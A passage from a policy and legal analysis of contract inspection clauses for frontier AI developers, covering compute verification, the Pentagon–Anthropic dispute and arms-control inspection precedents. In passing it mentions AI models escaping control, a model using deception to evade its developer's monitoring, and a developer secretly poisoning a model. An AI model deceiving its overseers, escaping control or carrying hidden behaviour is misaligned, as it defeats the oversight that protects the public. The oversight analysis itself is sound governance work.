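The notice period should depend on what the inspectors want to check. A week's notice does little harm to an inspection of training logs if the government already holds cryptographic hashes of the logs. Inspections to find out who can ordinarily copy the model weights should need no notice, because a company can remove people from its list of authorized users in an afternoon.

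Brundage and colleagues recommend timing each review according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's management and security once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically.

The clause also needs to list the events that allow an extra inspection, partly to protect the developer from politically motivated visits. The definition of a "critical safety incident" in the July text of the FRONTIER Act is a good starting list. It includes theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring. The models' escape at OpenAI would probably have qualified as a loss of control. The clause should add an unexplained gap in the computing accounts and a credible report from an employee.

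### What happens after a refusal

When a company withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can likewise presume a violation when a state won't cooperate. The clause could treat an unjustified refusal as a failed inspection, so that a developer would gain nothing by hiding a bad log.

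The developer needs a quick way to challenge an unreasonable demand. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an expedited hearing for developers that receive an emergency order, at which the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and willful violations would be crimes. An inspection clause could provide for a similar hearing, though a contract can't create crimes. The developer would have to preserve the disputed records during the dispute.

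### Who should inspect

Most existing clauses give the access rights to contracting officers, but few officers could tell whether a training log was plausible. They may also be reluctant to report a serious fault in a model their own agency depends on. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, has more relevant expertise and less reason to protect the purchase.

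CAISI may be too small to carry out the inspections, a problem that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies in a proposed framework that would require CAISI to test models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staffing and tools. The institute also notes that because there are roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch.

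Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors because they don't want to depend entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* suggests that the government do the auditing first and gradually hand it to approved private firms if a healthy market develops. Starting with the government seems sensible, especially since the Pentagon had trouble finding enough private assessors for its cybersecurity program.

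The three frontier AI bills differ on who would inspect developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before either internal use or public release. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act rely on independent verification organizations. MONITOR would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the SAFE draft would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

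The SAFE draft would also let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what inputs they use in development. Checking a limit on inputs such as computing power would require the same logs and accounts as an inspection clause. The draft may still change, as Representative Don Beyer, one of its sponsors, said they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

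A contract could require resident evaluators like SAFE's, who would learn a company's systems much as defense auditors with on-site offices do. A contract is a weaker tool than SAFE in other respects. An agency can refuse to use a model it considers dangerous, but it would have trouble justifying a clause that let it stop the developer from selling that model to the public.

Private auditors need strict independence rules because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would inspect. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and make people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want an alternative to companies choosing and paying their own auditors. An inspection clause could provide one by having the government pay.

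Under the July FRONTIER text, a verification organization would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protections, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a stronger incentive to report problems, though it might also lead them to avoid the riskiest models.

CAISI should probably lead the inspections, with a small resident team at each developer and cleared private specialists for subjects such as chip security. The contracting officer would keep the power to withhold payment. Existing audit clauses let that officer act through an authorized representative, so the new clause would only have to name CAISI as that representative.

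### Checking one training run

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets while letting inspectors answer their question. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a developer has agreed to train no model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has declared a training run that used 25,000 chips for 100 days.

Each chip can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and the developer says that they averaged 40 percent of full speed. At that rate, the chips together would have performed 10¹⁹ operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to 8.64 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 86 percent of the limit.

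The answer depends heavily on the 40 percent utilization figure. If the chips averaged 47 percent, the run used about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations and exceeded the limit. Inspectors could miss this violation even if they counted every chip.

The inspectors can make a second estimate from the model itself. A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations equals six times the number of weights, multiplied by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in the training data. If the model has 600 billion weights and trained on 24 trillion tokens, the estimate is again 8.64 × 10²⁵ operations. The weight and token counts are valuable secrets. The inspectors could read them in a locked room on a computer the developer controls, or both sides could approve a program that does the multiplication and displays only the result.

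A dishonest developer could have invented figures that agree, so the inspectors also need to test them. Suppose the developer saved a copy of the weights every hour and sent the government a fingerprint of each. The inspectors choose 5 of the run's 2,400 hours at random, and the developer repeats the training for those hours on the same kind of chips. An approved program checks whether the results match the saved copies and measures how much work the chips did in an hour. The inspectors never see the weights, and the test repeats only about 0.2 percent of the run.

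Baker and colleagues list this kind of partial repetition among their methods but warn of unsolved technical problems. For instance, a developer might design code or data to fool the test. The program would also have to allow for small differences, since chips don't always produce identical results when they repeat a calculation.

The inspectors then check how the developer used the rest of the data center. It has 40,000 chips, which provide 4 million chip-days over the 100 days.

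| Use | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Declared training run | 2,500,000 |
| Serving customers | 1,000,000 |
| Small experiments | 240,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 160,000 |
| Unexplained | 100,000 |
| Total | 4,000,000 |

At 40 percent of full speed, the unexplained chip-days amount to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer had secretly added all of them to the declared run, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁵, which is under the limit. The inspectors would still compare power readings with the logs and ask the engineers on duty what the chips were doing, because the gap could come from a smaller training run or a mistake in the accounts.

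If the developer later spent another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the model's total would be about 1.01 × 10²⁶. The model would still comply with a limit on the initial run, but not with one that counted training as the July FRONTIER text does.

The inspectors' report would give the estimated total, the margin of error and the amount of unexplained chip time, but not the model's size, the training data or the code. It couldn't show whether the developer had copied the weights to another data center and continued training there. To check that, the inspectors would need records from the developer's other sites and its cloud providers, and a hidden site might not appear in those records.

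### Checking conduct as well as costs

Contractors could object that audit clauses exist to check bills, and that the government shouldn't use them to supervise research. This is largely right about the main audit clause. In *Newport News I*, the court refused to let auditors use a right to check costs to examine how a company ran itself.

Contractors have already accepted government reviews of how they hire people, guard secrets and respond to cyberattacks, under clauses other than the cost audit. The lesson of *Newport News I* is that an AI clause should also be separate from the cost audit and should contain promises about conduct that inspectors can check. For example, the developer could promise to report every run above the threshold and to protect its model weights to a named standard.

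The objection has more force when inspectors have to judge whether a model is safe. A cost auditor can compare an invoice with a payroll, but Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI auditors have no criteria that are both generally accepted and sufficiently detailed. The first version of a clause should therefore concentrate on facts, such as how much computing a training run used, who could copy the weights and whether the developer reported its test results accurately. Inspectors could make broader judgments about safety once agreed standards exist.

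### Inspectors as a security risk

Every inspector is another person a spy could bribe, threaten or impersonate. An inspector who visits several developers might also carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Baker and colleagues warn that badly designed verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate too much information and power in a few hands.

The risk of an inspection depends on what the inspectors need access to. In the worked example, they never handle the weights, so a corrupt inspector couldn't steal the model. Testing a version with few safeguards is more dangerous, because anyone who can query it may be able to get help with a cyberattack or a weapon. These tests should be run on the developer's premises, on computers that record everything the inspectors do, but the developer shouldn't be able to read the test questions.

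Brundage and colleagues point to methods that companies already use when investigating a possible merger. A "clean team" sees the confidential material in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Technology may also help. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software from OpenMined that lets a developer and an evaluator work together while each keeps its own material secret, though so far only on small systems that weren't in production.

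Inspectors should accept personal liability for leaks. Defense auditors refuse to sign nondisclosure agreements, but the clause should require private specialists to sign them, because a specialist might later work for a competitor.

With these precautions, a few vetted inspectors would probably add little to the risk from the developer's own staff, many of whom have much deeper access. The inspectors' files may be a bigger worry, because a database describing the security flaws of all five or so frontier developers would be an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service. CAISI should keep each developer's file on a separate system, give no inspector access to all of them, and leave the most sensitive details on the developer's premises.

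## Whether the government could obtain and enforce such a clause

A developer has to sign an inspection clause before the government can enforce it. Agencies can insist on unusual terms when a supplier needs their business, but frontier developers earn most of their money from other customers.

### A small customer

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with the company had a $200 million ceiling, about 1.2 percent of that quarter's revenue. This percentage overstates the agreement's importance, because the ceiling was spread over two years. Price cuts and discounts alone cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, three times the ceiling.

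Defense contractors depend far more on the government than Anthropic does. The US government accounted for 73 percent of Lockheed Martin's $71 billion in sales in 2024, according to the company's annual report. Losing that customer would wreck Lockheed, while Anthropic could replace the whole $200 million with little more than a day's sales. All federal agencies together committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts of every kind in 2026, less than half of what Anthropic took in during one quarter.

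The government has more influence through other companies. Many firms that sell to agencies build Claude into their products and may drop it if agencies object. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported that Figma, the design software company, had warned investors that a federal ban on Claude could hurt its own government sales. Anthropic estimated that a full ban would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

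### Why a developer might sign anyway

The chance to do classified work is one reason for a developer to accept inspection. According to the California order, DCSA vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. A developer that has been through this vetting already lets inspectors see its classified work, and might accept further inspection so that the effort of getting cleared isn't wasted. Some researchers probably also want to work on national security problems, whatever the contract pays.

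A government contract can also help a developer's reputation with private customers. After the government turned against Anthropic in early 2026, more than one hundred business customers contacted the company to express fear or doubt about working with it. Conversely, a bank or hospital might be reassured that federal inspectors had checked how a developer guards its models. This reputational benefit would matter more to a company seeking investors, as Anthropic is with its planned public offering.

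Government help with computing and energy could be worth much more to a developer than a contract. Nolan reports that Anthropic's operating expenses reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter, and that the company blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing. Cutting those expenses by just over 1 percent for one quarter would save Anthropic about $200 million. The government can offer land and power connections. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centers. A lease on such a site could include a right to inspect the data center. The FAR's limits on adding clauses to commercial purchases wouldn't prevent this, because the government would be the landlord, not the buyer.

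A developer may also sign a negotiated clause to avoid something worse, such as the SAFE AI Act, but it has little reason to make concessions now if it expects the bill to stall in Congress.

Developers also compete, so a company that admits inspectors may worry that rivals without inspectors will keep their secrets and avoid the distraction. Getting all developers to sign the same clause at once would therefore be easier than persuading one to go first.

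### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence of how the government bargains with a frontier developer comes from a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used its models, so it had to rely on the Pentagon's word, much as the government now relies on developers' word about their training.

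In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data on Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

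The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* supports the government, arguing that a company that can withhold or alter a critical technology, or attach conditions to its use, may endanger an operation even if it never intends sabotage. That is a fair point about any weapon the military can't operate without its manufacturer's consent, but it is weaker here because Anthropic could not switch off or change a model that the Pentagon had already deployed.

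On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions, which would treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

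Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The Pentagon formalized its designations in early March under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 and has so far won in California and lost in Washington.

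Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded their authority under the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin left agencies free to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means.

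The Washington case concerned the second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713. In April the federal appeals court there refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military purchasing during a war (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use for defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

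Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, so the Pentagon's power to use this designation against an American developer remains unsettled.

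### What this means for bargaining over inspection

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about permitted uses, not inspection. A developer's position on uses such as surveillance might not predict whether it would let officials check its training logs. Still, a few things about the dispute probably apply to an inspection clause.

A developer can afford to refuse the Pentagon. Even after Hegseth threatened to blacklist it, Anthropic turned down terms that at least some competitors seemed willing to accept. Neither the $200 million agreement nor the risk of losing billions from other customers changed the company's mind. A developer that saw inspection as a threat to its most valuable secrets might refuse just as firmly.

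The government's best response to a refusal is to buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and by May it had announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. Hegseth's January memo shows that a secretary can order a new term into all the department's AI contracts. A secretary could add an inspection clause the same way, and this could work if at least one or two leading developers agreed to it. If they all refused, the Pentagon would have to give up either the clause or the best models.

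Pressuring a developer through its other customers is legally riskier. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to order every defense contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department had already retreated from that position, telling the California court that Hegseth's directive would not stop defense contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The designation under section 3252 wouldn't even stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system.

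The D.C. Circuit's ruling could give officials more leverage if it stands. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the April order, in which the judges traced the designation to a refusal by Anthropic. A developer that wouldn't let inspectors see how it trained a military model might give the Pentagon a similar reason to fear hidden changes. Anthropic's petition argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The threat of such punishment might get a company to sign an inspection clause, but the company would probably then show inspectors as little as it could.

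Inspection might also have helped with the Pentagon's stated fear. Its lawyers eventually argued that Anthropic could secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. Section 3252 requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available before excluding a supplier, and Lin found no record of which alternatives the Pentagon had considered. One alternative was to let cleared inspectors examine the training data, logs and tests for each new military version. They might still have missed a carefully hidden behavior, but would have had a better chance of finding it than officials who could only test the finished model.

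### What the government obtained without a clause

In 2026 the government gained influence over developers through means that had little to do with purchasing. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and said it created no licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

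Export controls are a much bigger threat than a lost contract because they can reduce a developer's sales everywhere. A commentator in Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because a similar order could cost it billions of dollars. The same commentator expected Anthropic and the administration to reconcile within 48 hours, which proved far too optimistic.

On September 29, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The government expects minimum standards for their internal controls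 by January 31, 2027.

These measures don't make an inspection clause unnecessary. Testing before release, like testing under the GSA clause, misses undeclared training runs and models that the company never plans to release. Under the accord, the company promises to hire an auditor, but that promise doesn't by itself entitle the government to see the auditor's files. Outsiders also can't easily judge the testing framework, because officials were still refusing to release information about it in early November (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, The Information, November 2026).

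The accord should make a clause easier to get, though, because a developer that has let an outside auditor examine its records can hardly claim that such access is impossible. An agency could start by asking the developer to commit by contract to keep the auditor, follow the January standards, and give CAISI the audit reports and the evidence behind them. The developer's response would show whether it meant what it had promised voluntarily. The contract would let the government enforce that promise, and would burden the developer much less than a new inspection system.

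The export-control action could have the opposite effect. Officials who can order a model withdrawn may see little point in spending months negotiating a clause, and developers may think they have already given up enough. A clause would still be better for both sides in one respect, since it would set out in advance what inspectors could ask for and how the company could object. Anthropic might well have preferred such a clause to withdrawing two models.

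### Remedies for a broken promise

A developer could breach an inspection clause by refusing entry, withholding logs or submitting a false report. The agency could then withhold payments until the developer complied. The standard commercial terms also allow the government to respond to a breach by terminating the contract for cause and seeking damages. If a court later finds that the breach did not justify termination for cause, it treats the termination as one for the government's convenience, which requires no breach. Officials therefore take little legal risk in ending a contract, although the government may have to pay for work already done and some termination costs.

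Termination affects one contract, while suspension and debarment affect a company's business with the whole executive branch. Suspension is a temporary exclusion, usually during an investigation. Debarment normally lasts up to three years, and its grounds include fraud and a willful failure to perform a contract. The government must tell the company its reasons and let it respond. The government may use these powers to protect itself from an irresponsible contractor, but not to punish it. Lin noted that the supply-chain statute lacks these ordinary protections, perhaps because Congress was thinking of foreign adversaries.

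Both remedies have large exceptions. A debarred company can usually continue its existing contracts, and an agency can award it new ones for a compelling reason. An agency that relied heavily on a developer's model could easily find such a reason.

A developer that lies to inspectors also risks a suit under the False Claims Act. The act applies to a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment or uses a false statement to support one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a manager who certified a computing report without checking it could make the company liable. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

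Suppose a developer received $40 million for a subscription after falsely certifying that it had reported all its large training runs. If a court counted the whole price as the government's loss, the developer would owe triple that amount, $120 million, plus penalties. The $120 million is about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The developer would argue that the loss was much smaller because the agency had received a working model. If the subscription had cost one dollar, tripling the full price would produce only three dollars in damages.

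The act's provision for private lawsuits may be more valuable than the money. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, or $18 million to $36 million in this example. That gives employees a strong incentive to reveal a hidden training run, although some senior researchers may own shares worth more. The agency that uses the model doesn't have to start the case, but the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss it.

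The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court said that if the government keeps paying in full when it knows about a violation, that is very strong evidence against materiality. An agency that ignored a missing report for a year could therefore ruin a later case over a false report. The clause should state that compliance is material, as the DEI clause does, but a court would also look at what officials did when they learned of a breach.

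### Whether officials would use them

The government has shown it will cut off a leading developer. Within a week of Trump's order, the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems, and several other agencies had blocked or suspended it. Civilian agencies could do this quickly because they did not yet depend much on any one model. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

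The Pentagon found it harder to give Claude up. It gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. A month later Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited in the California order, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it. The administration was still defending the ban on Anthropic in court at the time.

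This was a bitter public argument that personally involved the president. Most breaches of an inspection clause would be more routine, such as a late computing report or an engineer who was never available for an interview. A contracting officer might reasonably decide that such problems weren't worth disrupting a service thousands of people used every day. DCAA's long disuse of its subpoena power also suggests that officials might not enforce the clause in such cases.

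Officials also don't always choose the ordinary remedy. According to the legal blog Notice & Comment, the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through normal procurement channels, but instead invoked a rarely used security law. A developer considering an inspection clause would have reason to worry both that officials would ignore a competitor's violations and that they would punish its own too harshly if it fell out of favor.

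A fixed schedule of penalties would help with both problems. For example, the agency could automatically withhold part of each payment while a required log was missing, and could end the contract only if CAISI found a serious breach and the developer had been given a chance to respond. The agency would still need a second model that its staff had tested and could switch to within weeks. Otherwise, the developer would know that the agency couldn't realistically terminate the contract.

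## Using contract access to verify an international agreement

Even if a developer obeyed an inspection clause, only the US government would see the results. Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If American officials inspected every American developer and announced that they had found nothing wrong, China would have to decide whether to believe them.

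China would have good reason to doubt the inspectors' findings, because the inspectors would work for one party to the agreement, and that party might be the one breaking it. Contract inspectors look for things that a company is hiding from its customer. If the Pentagon had ordered a secret training run, inspectors from the same administration would have little reason to report it to China and probably wouldn't be allowed to.

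### What inspectors may tell other countries

Instead of nondisclosure agreements, DCAA relies on a criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905). The act protects trade secrets and confidential facts about a company's processes and operations, unless the law authorizes disclosure. It would probably cover the amount of computing used to train an unreleased model. It has no general exception for disclosures to foreign governments.

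An agency can't always get around this by writing a rule. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler objected when officials planned to release employment data it had submitted as a defense contractor. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Labor Department's disclosure rules were not enough to authorize the release, partly because they didn't rest on a power Congress had granted.

Getting the developer's consent is simpler. The act protects the company's secrets, so a contract clause allowing officials to pass on certain facts would probably be enough. For instance, the developer might accept disclosure of a training run's estimated total compute but not of the model's size.

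Classification is a separate obstacle, because the government can classify its own inspectors' reports. If a report described a model built for the Pentagon or weaknesses in the developer's security, officials would have reason to keep it from a rival country.

### Reporting national findings

The least intrusive way to involve other countries is for American inspectors to carry out the inspections and for the government to send their findings to an international body. This would require the developer's consent or a statute, and every country would have to use the same reporting format. The body would also need experts who could tell whether a reported figure was plausible.

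An international body that relied on national reports would know only what the US government told it. The developer could reduce this problem by sending the digital fingerprints of its daily logs to the body and the US government at the same time. In a later dispute, the body could ask for a particular log and use its fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. But a hidden training run might have no log. National reports would probably be enough between allies, but rivals would want to see more for themselves.

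### Making contractors admit international inspectors

A contract could require the developer to let foreign or international inspectors into its data centers. Lawyers considered this idea for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that opens private chemical plants to international inspection. In 1991, Carnahan wrote in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* that the treaty might lead to routine inspections of thousands of private American sites, and that inspectors might reasonably ask to see as many as 50,000 others. Some owners would surely refuse. One proposed solution was for federal contractors to consent in advance, but Carnahan thought this would solve only part of the problem.

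In 1998 Congress barred the government from requiring anyone, as a condition of getting a federal contract, to waive a constitutional right for the purposes of the Chemical Weapons Convention (22 U.S.C. 6712). *Protection of constitutional rights of contractors*, also in the U.S. Code, repeats the ban in procurement law but still lets agencies require inspections to check that a contractor is performing its contract.

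Another section of the U.S. Code requires officials to ask the owner or operator for consent to a treaty inspection. If refused, they can seek a warrant. The Justice Department had advised Congress in *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) that inspections by consent or warrant would be constitutional.

The ban covers only the chemical weapons treaty, so it doesn't make a similar AI clause unlawful, but it is still the best evidence of how Congress might react to such a clause. A drafter might do better to write the agreement's limits into the contract as promises by the developer. Inspectors who checked the computing limit would then be checking contract performance, which Congress was willing to allow even for chemical weapons. The government would still have to explain how the limit related to its purchase.

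Companies also worry more about international inspectors than about American ones. Carnahan pointed out that international inspectors would normally be immune from prosecution for official acts, and the organization employing them could do little more than withhold their pay or dismiss them. An inspector who stole a secret might be treated as a hero at home. The draft treaty tried to limit this danger by keeping the most sensitive information, such as plant blueprints, on the company's premises.

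Carnahan's other answer was compensation. Under a NATO rule, when one ally's forces cause damage in another's territory, the host government pays the victim and recovers 75 percent from the visiting forces' government. If an AI agreement worked this way, the US government would pay a developer that proved a $400 million loss, then recover $300 million from the international body. Proving a loss would be difficult, because a stolen training method might turn up in a foreign company's model months later with nothing to show where it came from. Compensation also wouldn't reduce the danger if someone stole the weights of a dangerous model.

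### The nuclear inspection clause

Defense contracts already include a clause about inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, the United States declares certain nuclear-related activities to the IAEA and may have to let it visit the sites. Federal regulations require the companies involved to report these activities to the Commerce Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

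*Requirement for Contractor to Notify DoD* (2009), clause 252.204-7010 of the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR (the DFARS), requires a contractor that has to report such activities to also notify the Pentagon immediately. The contractor must say where its defense work is located and whether an IAEA visit to the declared site could expose that work.

Under the final rule in the Federal Register (2009), the Pentagon can then assess the site's security to decide whether and how to give the IAEA access, or its program manager can ask for a national security exclusion. For an assessment, the Pentagon gives at least 30 days' notice, and the contractor must let Pentagon officials in. If the Pentagon applies an exclusion, the contractor must keep the IAEA out. Otherwise, the contractor must use managed access to protect the defense work during the IAEA's visit.

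The clause therefore protects sites and does not give the IAEA access to them, which comes from the Additional Protocol and the laws that carry it out. The only inspectors the clause requires the contractor to admit are the Pentagon's own. A 2024 Federal Register notice gives its purpose as protecting "information or activities with national security significance", and estimates that ten contractors a year will have to respond. DFARS's *Contract clause* limits it to research and major weapons programs that involve nuclear materials or closely related technology. The clause still had the same number in May 2026.

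The Pentagon would probably want a similar exclusion in any AI agreement, where it could weaken verification much more. If a developer ran a military model in the data center where it trained its next commercial one, an exclusion meant for the military model could keep foreign inspectors away from both. Negotiators could guard against this by requiring developers to do large training runs in buildings without classified work.

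Defense contractors have reason to worry that foreign inspections will cost them other government work. In December 1987, Senator Pete Wilson warned President Ronald Reagan about a General Dynamics factory in San Diego that made launchers for cruise missiles. A new treaty with the Soviet Union clearly allowed inspections of one building, and defense officials thought it also covered two others, where the company hoped to build launchers for a different missile, the MX. If it did, Wilson argued in a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *State, Defense Depts. Differ on Soviet Plant Inspections*, the Air Force "cannot award the work to General Dynamics at this facility." An AI developer could likewise fear that admitting Chinese inspectors would cost it Pentagon business worth far more than the contract with the inspection clause.

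### Soviet inspectors in Utah

Wilson was worried about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles. The treaty also produced the best precedent for joint inspection of a private company. Hercules, a defense contractor, had made rocket motors for one of the banned missiles, the Pershing II, at a plant in Magna, Utah. From July 1988, Soviet inspectors accompanied by American escorts monitored the plant around the clock.

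According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history, each country could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union was still assembling a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, although Hercules had stopped making Pershing motors there in June 1987. The Magna plant was the only American defense plant that Soviet inspectors ever monitored continuously, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

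The inspectors could not enter the plant, where Hercules was still making other rocket motors, so they worked at its edge. The Federation of American Scientists history describes a two-mile double fence around the 185-acre site and a single exit road that every vehicle large enough to carry the longest stage of a banned missile had to use. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Soviet team watched the departing traffic, patrolled the fence, and inspected missile stages and any declared cargo more than 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter. American escorts confirmed the measurements.

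The inspectors' right to be there came from the treaty, not from a procurement clause. The Pentagon created an On-Site Inspection Agency to carry out the treaty, and its small staff at Magna included contract, technical and security specialists. They worked with the plant's managers on the fence and on training every employee about the treaty and security. The agency's director, General Lajoie, praised Hercules for its "cooperation" after a difficult start. Contracts mattered mainly for practical tasks such as building the inspection site, though Hercules presumably also wanted to stay on good terms with the military, which bought its rocket motors.

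The two governments settled many details only in December 1989, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived, when they signed a memorandum setting out procedures for patrols, vehicles and monitoring equipment. The Soviet side paid for its inspectors' $1.6 million housing complex. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) recorded some lessons for later treaties, including that the government should train inspectors and escorts months in advance and give affected contractors a chance to respond to proposals about their property.

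Magna is an encouraging precedent for AI because a private plant kept working and kept foreigners out of its buildings while inspectors from a hostile country watched the gate. But a rocket motor is big and has to leave by road, whereas model weights can leave through a cable. Inspectors at the gate of an AI data center could count chips going in and out, but they would need access to the computers, or at least to the results of a test both sides trusted, to find out what the chips were computing.

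The arrangements at Votkinsk may be a better model for that. Eight times a year, American inspectors could choose a missile and look inside its canister to check that it wasn't banned. The Soviet Union did not know in advance which one they would choose. In a joint AI inspection, the foreign team could choose which hours of a training run the developer had to repeat, while American officials supervised the test.

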